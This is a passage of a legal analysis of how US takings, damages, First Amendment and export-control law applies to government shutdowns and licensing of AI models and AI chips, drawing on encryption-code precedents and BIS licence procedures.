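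A temporary ban is not automatically a taking either. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a total loss of the land for those months, and told courts to use the general test from an earlier case about Penn Central, the railway company. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, lists the test's factors as the drop in value, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the "character" of what the government did, and admits the last is often mysterious.

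The developer has a weak case on these factors. If the model has a commercial life of six months, 18 days is a tenth of it, and the Supreme Court has allowed zoning rules that cut land values by around three quarters without compensation. A company that entered a licensed industry also had reason to expect that the regulator might interrupt its business. The owners of a savings bank that regulators seized in 1990 brought a takings claim after many other suits had failed, and the court dismissed it, according to the Department of Justice's *Franklin Savings Corporation v. United States*.

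It is also unclear what property the government would have taken. Musser points out that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. But a shutdown leaves the weights secret and in the developer's possession. The developer would have a much stronger claim for compensation if the government ordered it to publish them.

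The developer's contracts with its customers are property too, but the government may not have to compensate the developer for ending them. Omnia, a trading company, had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the manufacturer's whole output for 1918 and told it not to deliver to Omnia, which put its loss at $990,000. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation because the government had taken the steel, while Omnia's contract "was not appropriated but ended". The justices worried that ruling for Omnia would make the government pay for an "appalling number" of contracts.

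The result was different a year later, when the government took the place of a buyer whose ship was under construction. The government got the benefit of the buyer's earlier payments, plans and inspections, and the Supreme Court found that it had taken the buyer's contract rights. So a cloud company's customers might have a claim if officials cut them off to use the same chips themselves under the existing contracts. If officials only make the service stop, both the developer and its customers, including firms in the position of Legion LegalTech, would most likely lose under *Omnia*.

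The rule has critics. In February 2026 the Manhattan Institute (2026), a conservative think tank, urged the Supreme Court to hear a case, arguing that the Federal Circuit's decision had left the government free to end private contract rights without paying.

*Omnia* dealt with lawful government action, and the developer's shutdown was unlawful. The unlawfulness doesn't make the loss a taking, but it probably doesn't rule one out either. The Federal Circuit held in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) that a taking can occur even when officials misapply the law, as long as they act within the general scope of their duties. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), it let landlords seek compensation for the pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had found that the health agency behind the ban lacked the power to impose it. But the landlords had tenants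 living in their buildings against their wishes, which courts treat as a physical taking, and the developer suffered no comparable occupation.

A developer that sells to the government could also sue for breach of contract under the Tucker Act, but the government has a special defence. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government had sold silk to a buyer who then missed the chance to resell it at a profit because another arm of the government had stopped rail shipments of silk. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a seller for its "public and general acts" as a government. This defence would be weaker against the hypothetical claim because an order against one named developer is not very general, but the claim could still cover only the federal share of the lost sales.

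### Suing the officials personally

Suing an official for ordinary negligence does not avoid the exceptions above, because since 1988 the law has turned such a suit into one against the United States. That leaves claims that an official violated the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from narcotics agents over an unlawful search, although no statute provided for such a suit.

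The pyjama manufacturers also sued five former commissioners for denying them a fair procedure, but the D.C. Circuit gave the commissioners absolute immunity. Since then the Supreme Court has made the *Bivens* remedy very hard to extend, most clearly in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). Robert Boule said that a Border Patrol agent had assaulted him on his own property near the Canadian border, then retaliated when he complained. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that courts should not allow a new damages remedy if there is even one reason to think Congress is better placed to decide on it. The Court rejected Boule's claims, citing respect for Congress's role and, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Egbert v. Boule* (2022) explains, national security.

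Wasserman, in *Court constricts, even if it does not quite eliminate, damages actions under Bivens*, reads *Egbert v. Boule* as leaving a little of the remedy in place. Sotomayor (2022), writing for three justices in that case, thought existing precedent already allowed the assault claim and accused the majority of going to "extraordinary lengths" to avoid saying so. But the three agreed with the majority that the retaliation claim should fail, so no justice would have allowed it.

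This matters to an AI developer that suspects officials shut down its model to punish it for criticising them. It can still ask a court to stop the punishment, but it almost certainly can't get damages from the official, because the case would be a new kind, national security is usually involved, and Congress wrote a licensing statute without such a remedy. Few officials could pay $50 million anyway. A large developer can't normally recover its lawyers' fees either, because the main statute on fees excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees.

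### Should a regulator pay for its mistakes?

Judge Stapleton, writing for the majority in the fruit case, gave the best defence of the current law. Regulators always act on incomplete evidence. If a wrong call could cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, the safest course for an official would be to wait for better data, and people might eat poisoned grapes in the meantime. He asked what the next FDA commissioner would do after the government had lost such a case. An official who suspects that a model can help someone build a weapon has an even harder decision, because the evidence may depend on a few test conversations. If the government were liable for a shutdown that cost $50 million over 18 days, each day it kept the shutdown in place to be sure would cost it about $2.8 million.

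Congress seems to have had similar worries in 1946. The Act also excludes claims for damage from a quarantine, which was probably the closest thing to a precautionary shutdown that Congress knew at the time.

Judge Roth, writing for the six dissenters, thought the threat of liability would make officials run their tests properly without stopping them from acting on good results. If testing grapes for cyanide was too difficult to do reliably, the commissioner could have banned the fruit without a test. Her argument is strongest where the mistake is technical, as with the misread logs. It is less persuasive where the evaluators did everything right and the evidence was still ambiguous, which may be more common with frontier models.

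Liability may change officials' behavior less than both judges assumed, because the Treasury now pays most judgments automatically from a standing fund, and an official whose agency's budget is untouched may barely notice. This weakens both Stapleton's fear that liability makes regulators timid and Roth's hope that it makes them careful. That leaves an argument about fairness. If the public benefits from caution, it's hard to see why one company should bear the whole cost when the caution turns out to be unlawful. The immunity is also uneven. After *Berkovitz*, the government might have to pay people harmed when an office approves a model without a compulsory safety check, but it almost certainly pays nothing when an office shuts one down without a compulsory hearing.

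Congress has sometimes paid regulated companies anyway. Before the pyjama manufacturers lost their appeal, it passed *Public Law 97-395* (1982), which let companies claim their losses from the Tris ban. The companies had an unusually sympathetic case because the fabric had to meet a federal fire standard. Congress had also promised in advance to compensate some owners of pesticides that the government took off the market, and *A.M. Lewis, Inc. v. United States* (1981) was a claim under that kind of scheme. In 1988 Congress cut back the scheme, so most manufacturers now need a special appropriation to get paid.

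Musser's 2026 article suggests that laws forcing AI developers to disclose secrets should include a compensation procedure from the start. He has in mind laws such as California's on training data, which xAI challenged in December 2025. A judge refused to block that law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required summaries threatened any trade secret. Musser bases his proposal on an older pesticide statute, under which companies went to arbitration over the value of their data before they could go to court. He thinks such a procedure would make judges less likely to strike down a whole law or second-guess the amount paid.

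The same approach could work for shutdowns. Congress could have the government pay the developer a fixed daily amount, up to a cap, whenever a court finds that an order broke a mandatory rule. The developer would not need to prove negligence or a taking, and the government would know the most it could owe before acting. But a cap low enough to reassure a cautious regulator might cover only a small part of a $50 million loss, and Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying.

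## Licences for speech and for encryption software (1965 to 2000)

An applicant for a licence to publish has much stronger rights than an applicant for a licence to sell. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, makes nearly every publishing licence suspect, and a court can strike down the whole licensing scheme instead of sending one application back to the agency. These rights matter most to exporters, who have few claims except constitutional ones. Whether the First Amendment helps an AI company depends on whether a model, or the text it produces, is speech. The closest precedents are lawsuits from the 1990s about encryption software.

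### The film censor's duties

A prior restraint is a government ban or licence requirement that stops speech before anyone publishes it. The legal presumption against it dates to England's old licensing laws, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*. One reason for the presumption is that a government must persuade a court to punish a publisher after publication, whereas a licensing official can block a work by refusing permission or doing nothing. Another is that outsiders can't judge whether the official was fair because they haven't seen the work. Publishers may also tone down what they say to stay on good terms with the official. A late licence costs a chip seller money, but it suppresses a publisher's speech for as long as the delay lasts.

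In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court set out what a censorship scheme must contain. Ronald Freedman had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have received a licence, but convicted him. The Board had no deadline for its decisions, and a theatre owner who disagreed with it had to sue. In the only reported case that recorded the timing, the first court ruling took four months, and the film's final vindication on appeal took six months. Maryland's highest court had overturned the Board in every reported case.

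The justices threw out the conviction and required three safeguards:

1. The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short period fixed in advance.
2. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.
3. The censor must start the court case and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.

In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a model. That procedure gave the judge two days after the hearing to decide, whereas a "reasonable time" for an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act can be a year or two. Freedman could also challenge the scheme without first applying for a licence, so he avoided the long wait that most applicants face.

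Licences for ordinary businesses that deal in speech need fewer safeguards. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), the city required licences for adult bookshops and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application, but other city inspectors had to sign off first and had no deadline. Six justices found this unconstitutional for businesses engaged in speech. Justice O'Connor, writing for three of them, kept the requirements of a time limit and prompt court review but dropped the city's duty to go to court. She reasoned that Dallas was checking applicants' general qualifications, not judging particular books, and that a shop that can't open without a licence has a strong reason to sue, whereas a film distributor might abandon one film. The other three justices would have kept the city's duty to go to court as well.

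The Court relaxed the rule on court review in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), another case about an adult bookshop. It still required a prompt court decision, not just a prompt chance to sue, but held that ordinary court procedures are normally quick enough when officials apply neutral criteria. Littleton had eight such criteria, including unpaid taxes and recent convictions for certain crimes, and its officials had about 40 days to apply them. Justice Stevens warned that the possibility of a quick ruling would not be enough against a real censor.

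A licence for an AI model could be of either kind. An office that checks whether a developer has paid a fee and filed a safety plan resembles Littleton's, while one that reads a model's answers and finds them too dangerous to release resembles Maryland's Board, provided the answers are speech. O'Connor's reason for dropping the third safeguard fits AI developers badly. They have plenty of money at stake, but may still avoid going to court because they need the officials' goodwill.

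### The hydrogen bomb article

The presumption against prior restraint has a national security exception, which a judge applied to technical information in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court to block publication under the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He barred publication while the case continued, reasoning that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage a cherished right, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

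The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published that autumn. The appeals court never ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the precedent is weak. His reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the test that two justices proposed in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, under which the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Giving another country's weapons programme a modest head start doesn't seem to meet that test.

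Even so, a judge who hears that a model could help someone make a pathogen would face much the same choice as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case, and might well err on the side of a ban, as he did. But the government had to persuade Warren first, whereas the June 2026 letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect the same day, without a judge. The *Progressive* case ended because the secret got out, and a ban on a model could become equally pointless once its weights are public. An order against a hosted model remains effective for longer because the developer can withdraw the model at any time.

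### A book, a floppy disk and Snuffle

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software under the same regulations as tanks, because officials feared that foreign intelligence targets would use it to hide their communications.

Phil Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed source code for strong ciphers. The department said the book needed no licence. It then ruled that a floppy disk holding the same code was a "defense article" and did need one. Karn lost two internal appeals and sued.

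In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. The arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the government's designation of defence articles, so the claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) failed. Both sides agreed that the court could still hear the constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the code was speech and applied a test from a case about burning draft cards. Courts use this test when a rule restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its message. It requires the government to have an important interest and to restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

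Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the internet or type it in from the book. Richey refused to consider this, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which made the test very easy for the government to pass. An exporter of model weights would face the same problem if equally good weights were already available from China and the judge refused to consider that.

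While Karn appealed, the President moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English, though it later said it did not restrict the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the trial court. In 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel ordered the government not to enforce the rules against him, but she suspended the order during the appeal, so he couldn't rely on it.

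In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a how-to manual, can control a computer directly. Fletcher responded that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. She also rejected the argument that any "direct functionality", however slight, removes constitutional protection.

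Then she applied the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, a standard she thought was little better than none. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. An internal appeal only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and the regulations ruled out court review. The scheme therefore lacked the first two safeguards, and she didn't need to decide whether the third applied.

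The vague deadlines and the exemption from court review, which weaken an exporter's case under the APA, are reasons under *Freedman* to strike down the licence. A developer who could show that its export was speech would therefore start with a good case. Fletcher added that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience still restricts the speaker, so a developer would not have to rely on the rights of users abroad.

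She kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software is not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. The government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the court did not have to decide whether the *Progressive* exception applied. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had misunderstood how people use encryption code. In his view, a few academics read it, but nearly everyone else uses it to keep messages secret. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own academic work, but not the whole scheme.

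### The rules change before the courts finish

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in a brief order, also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). A withdrawn opinion binds no court, though a later judge may still find it persuasive.

The government changed the rules before the rehearing. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in January by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), let people publish most freely available encryption source code online without prior review if they emailed the agency the web address, or sent it a copy of the code, by the time they posted it. The Ninth Circuit returned Bernstein's case to Judge Patel.

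Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, still got a ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version containing the controlled code. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

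In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated the code's function as something that may justify regulating it, not as a reason to deny it protection. The court used the draft-card test, as Richey had, but said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". That standard is much more useful to a developer, who could demand evidence that withholding a model prevents harm. The judges did not decide whether the encryption rules met it, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new version of the rules.

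Karn let his case end as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2010) that this was less satisfying than winning, but that for practical purposes he had got everything he wanted. Bernstein continued his case because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. He lost in 2003 because he could not show a concrete threat of enforcement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* and his own statement. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), he counted four earlier court decisions in his favour and quoted a government lawyer's assurance that researchers needn't email the agency every time they changed an algorithm.

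*Junger* is the only appeal ruling on encryption code as speech that still stands, and it left open whether the government may require a licence. A later challenge to the arms export rules also ended without a ruling on the constitutional question. The Second Circuit (2020) agreed that the law firm Stagg did not need a licence for what it planned to do, and dismissed its constitutional claim as moot. Officials who expect to lose a First Amendment case over AI could end it the same way by loosening their order, and the developer may be happy to accept.

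### Is a model speech?

An AI company can publish its research, release a model's weights, or let customers use the model over the internet. Research is the easiest case, because a paper describing a training method is speech and the training code is very close to Snuffle, the encryption program in *Bernstein*. If the government required a licence to publish either, *Junger* and the reasoning in *Bernstein* would both help the developer.

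It is harder to argue that model weights are speech. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code, so they look more like object code. The developer could answer that researchers publish weights for others to study and build on, and that few people can read a musical score either, although some people can. Bernstein won partly because he had undisputed evidence that cryptographers write code for each other to read, and a developer would need similar evidence about weights. Nelson's argument would also be stronger, since most people who download a model want to use it.

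The leading decision on whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported. However, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive those words.

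Character Technologies had compared its chatbots to characters in video games and people on social media, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Judge Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model), as quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a human who means to communicate something. They cited a case in which the owners of Blackie, a talking cat, challenged a city's business licence rules, and the judges doubted that a cat had free speech rights. Character Technologies called the comparison with the cat "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

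*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, criticised Conway's analysis as "cursory", and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that she was wrong. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) took a middle position, that the First Amendment may protect some AI output but not necessarily all of it. The critics have a point about the reasoning, but the ruling decided little, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called it a "punt". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it. Garcia was also seeking compensation after a death, and a court could allow that and still object to a licensing requirement that stops a model from answering anyone. The 2026 ruling that officials had probably retaliated against Anthropic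 doesn't settle whether AI output is protected either, because it protected only the company's own public statements.

The better argument may be that users have a right to receive the text a model produces. A person who asks a model about tax law or Roman history wants to read the answer, whether or not anyone meant to say it. A court that accepted this right would not need to decide whether a machine can speak, and Conway has already let a company assert the right for its users. It would be safest to rely on US users, because foreigners abroad can rarely claim constitutional rights.

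The government's best reply is that access to a hosted model is a service or tool that happens to deliver its results in words. The customer receives no copy of the model and pays for work, such as finding bugs in a program. In *Bernstein*, an official said the National Security Agency wanted encryption software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does", and Commerce could make the same argument about a model. It could add that states license doctors and lawyers, who also do much of their work through speech.

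This reply is strongest for a model acting as an agent, which can break into a computer system without anyone reading its output. It is weaker if officials fear that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The danger then comes from what the reader learns, as it did with Morland's article, so a restriction on that ground looks content-based. Courts judge content-based restrictions far more strictly than the encryption rules in *Karn*. The government would do better to bring a judge evidence about the dangerous answers, as it did in 1979, than to require a licence for everything the model writes. A court might then order the developer to block those answers and leave the rest of the service running.

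## Export licences for AI chips (2018 to 2026)

A processor isn't speech, so a chip seller can't use the free-speech arguments that helped Bernstein and Junger. It can't rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) either. The export regulations set a deadline for almost every step, but the seller has very little power to make a judge enforce them.

### Ninety days on paper

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rules on handling applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, give it 90 calendar days either to resolve an application or to refer it to the President. The clock starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic system. If every department takes all the time it has, and they disagree at each level, the steps add up to exactly 90 days:

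| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | BIS registers the application |
| 9 | BIS approves it, warns of a refusal, returns it, asks for more information, or refers it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State |
| 39 | Those departments recommend approval or denial |
| 53 | If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, an interagency group, decides |
| 58 | Last day for a department to appeal |
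| 69 | The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote |
| 74 | Last day for a department to appeal again |
| 85 | The Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, votes |
| 90 | Last day for the head of a department to appeal to the President, who has no deadline |

Only government departments can appeal from one level to the next, though the applicant may give information in person to the Operating Committee. If a department makes no recommendation within its 30 days, the regulations treat it as having no objection. This works like a deemed approval rule, but it protects BIS from slow departments and doesn't help an applicant when BIS itself is slow.

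The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question, while officials check a foreign buyer, and while the government seeks assurances from another country or gives Congress a required notice. The applicant can also agree to a pause to negotiate conditions, and a company that wants the licence will seldom refuse. If BIS returns an application as deficient, the corrected version starts again at day zero. An application that the exporter first submitted 200 days ago may therefore still be well within the limit.

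If BIS intends to refuse, it must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. The letter gives the legal basis, any changes to the application that might lead to approval, and as much of the reasoning as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, without further notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. A refusal that BIS decides on day 90 may not be final until day 140.

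An appeal against a refused licence goes to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or to an official the Under Secretary picks. Under BIS's *Part 756*, the decision must come "within a reasonable time" and include written reasons, and it is final. The refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. The current Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly reviews applications personally, so he may be reconsidering his own decision.

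Even after granting a licence, BIS can suspend or revoke it "without notice", and can order a shipment back while it is at sea.

### What Congress took away

Courts cannot enforce this timetable under the APA, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts functions carried out under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking, licensing and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821(a)).

Section 4821(a) closes off the usual lawsuit and also lets BIS issue rules without inviting public comment, so the agency's January 2026 rule on H200 chips could take effect on the day of publication. The section's two exceptions concern penalties, so a company gets a hearing if BIS accuses it of breaking the rules but not if it applies for a licence.

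There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Licensing decisions often rest on intelligence about a buyer, and a judge who allowed exports for a few weeks could not get the chips back. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the exemption, because the regulations already let BIS show a judge classified evidence that the exporter never sees. The exemption also covers routine applications, such as one to send an older chip to a customer in Canada.

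Section 4815 of the same title of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, requires licensing decisions to be made "in an expeditious manner", with openness about an application's status and the reasons for any refusal. It also records the "sense of Congress" that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but this is not binding. The 90-day limit comes from the regulations and a 1995 executive order, although BIS, its critics in Congress and the exporters' trade association all call it statutory. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the 2018 Act codified the order's deadlines, but Congress said only that export controls "should be consistent with" the order's procedures. Whether the limit is statutory probably decides whether an exporter facing a late decision has any claim.

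### What is left for a judge to review

The main route left is ultra vires review, and the leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government says officials force Uyghurs and other minorities to work. In July 2020 Commerce added it and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List of foreign parties that generally can't receive US exports without a licence. The company denied using forced labour, petitioned Commerce without success, then sued and asked for a preliminary injunction.

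Its argument was decent. The Act requires the Secretary to keep a list of foreign threats "pursuant to the policy" set out in one paragraph, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph. This might have been a close question under the APA.

To win an ultra vires claim, however, a company has to show that Congress hasn't expressly barred all review, that it has no other way to get a court to review the question, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers by violating a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Exporters can meet the first two requirements, since the 2018 Act withdraws only APA review. Changji Esquel failed on the third because the Act also lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that no law prohibits, and nothing in it prohibited listing a company over human rights. Judge Gregory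 Katsas called the suit "a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt, and added that courts owe the government extra deference on foreign policy.

Eleven days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had decided *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to recipients on the Entity List. FedEx paid $500,000, then challenged the department's view that a carrier can be liable for aiding a violation it didn't know about. It argued that Congress had removed only APA review, so judges should still read the statute in the usual way. Judge Patricia Millett replied that this would restore the review Congress had taken away. A claimant must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

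If a chip exporter has waited 400 days and nothing paused the deadline, BIS has clearly missed it, but the deadline is set by regulation, not statute. The court in *Changji Esquel* doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can ever support an ultra vires claim, and the statutory term "expeditious" is too vague to count as a specific command. An exporter that was refused a licence would also struggle to argue that BIS got the facts wrong, because the court declined to examine the evidence behind a listing.

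The exporter might sue under the separate mandamus statute, which section 4821 doesn't mention. It could argue that officials have no discretion to miss the deadline, because under the rule BIS "will" resolve or refer every application by day 90. But the judge would probably weigh the six factors from *TRAC*, hear about the backlog, and be reluctant to intervene in a national security matter. Even if the exporter won, the application might only go to the President, who has no deadline.

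*Loper Bright* hasn't helped exporters much. In 2022 the judges held that ultra vires review was even harder on claimants than the deference that *Loper Bright* later ended. The Supreme Court took the same narrow view of ultra vires claims in 2025, in a dispute over storing nuclear waste in Texas. *Loper Bright* improved the position of most other litigants in 2024, so the gap between them and exporters has widened. In a law review comment, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) expects courts to keep upholding broad national security findings by BIS.

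### How long exporters wait

BIS's average has risen by more than half since 2023, and the semiconductor industry's own figure for chips is higher:

| Period | Applications | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2023 | All, official figure | 38 days |
| 2024 | All, official figure | 60 days |
| 2025 | All, official figure | 62 days |
| First half of 2025 | Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, industry figure | 76 days |

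The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, which calls the pace expeditious and notes that the government shut down for 43 days late in 2025. The industry figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, compared the 62-day average with the earlier 38-day average and blamed the current leadership for the increase. She also wrote that BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% below its average for 2019 to 2023. Her comparison omits 2024, when the average wait had already reached 60 days, so on the official averages alone, most of the slowdown came under President Biden, before the Trump administration took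 office.

But those averages cover only the applications that BIS finished, so one that has been pending for two years doesn't raise them until it is decided. The US-China Business Council (2026), a trade association, found in an August survey that 66% of the companies that answered had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% for one to two years. Most said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. The survey covered only 31 firms, all of which sell to China and have a reason to complain, so it is better evidence about hard cases than about the typical wait. CSIS, whose survey leaned towards chip exporters, also found waits far above the official average.

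Part of the delay was deliberate. In February 2025 BIS told its licensing officers to "hold without action" every new application filed after February 5, according to the law firm Buchanan's alert *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications*. BIS gave no public explanation. By August thousands of applications were stuck, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Nvidia said in mid-July that the government had promised licences for its H20 chip, but more than two weeks later it had none. The Commerce Department replied that it would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised grave security questions.

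A hold like this resembles the freeze on immigration applications that a Massachusetts judge partly blocked in *Doe v. Trump*. Exporters couldn't bring a similar lawsuit because, unlike the immigrants, they can't sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

Staffing explains some of the rest. BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, which cites Bloomberg. Kessler also insists on checking nearly every application himself. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports that one current and two former employees said he does so because he fears a wrong decision. If they are right, more staff would help less than Warren's letter implies, because Kessler would still check nearly every application.

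### The H200 and the 25% share

The January 2026 rule sets its ceiling for H200-class chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth. To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay any order from a US customer or divert factory capacity that US customers need;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what US customers have received;
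- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep banned parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

An exporter that meets every condition gets a review but is not guaranteed a licence. The change gave applicants nothing they could enforce, because officials still make the final decision and section 4821 still applies. But it helped them a great deal in practice, since approvals covered hundreds of thousands of chips.

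The public knows the totals only because Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 Act to release normally confidential records (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). This confidentiality makes it hard for a company to show that BIS refused its application but approved a rival's identical one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Commerce did any serious security review before granting the licences, but critics of the approvals have no remedy either, because no court will examine whether it did.

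President Trump announced the government's 25% share as part of the policy on December 8, 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule doesn't list it as a condition. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) offers the likely explanation that the chips have to enter the United States for the laboratory test, and that a 25% tariff on such imports took effect on the same day as the rule.

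Routing the chips through customs matters because section 4815 states that "No fee may be charged" for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax on goods exported from a state. The *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act*, a U.S. House bill from October 2025, cites both provisions. The government can argue that a tariff is a charge on importing, which an exporter pays whatever the outcome of its application. An exporter would reply that the chips enter the country only because the licence requires it. That reply would be stronger if the tariff fell mainly on chips passing through to China.

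If a judge saw the payment as a licence fee, this would be the best ultra vires claim in the field. The fee ban is short, specific and mandatory, unlike the provision in *Changji Esquel*. The government would gain little by citing the 2025 bill as evidence that current law allows the payment, since the judges in that case gave no weight to a pending amendment. Recovering the money also looks more feasible than in most disputes with a regulator. An importer can challenge a tariff in the Court of International Trade, and a company that has paid an unlawful fee can seek its return in the Court of Federal Claims.

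It is hard to find someone who wants to sue. A seller is better off keeping most of the revenue from a sale to China than winning in court and then being refused a licence. A competitor may object to the whole arrangement, but it hasn't paid anything.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

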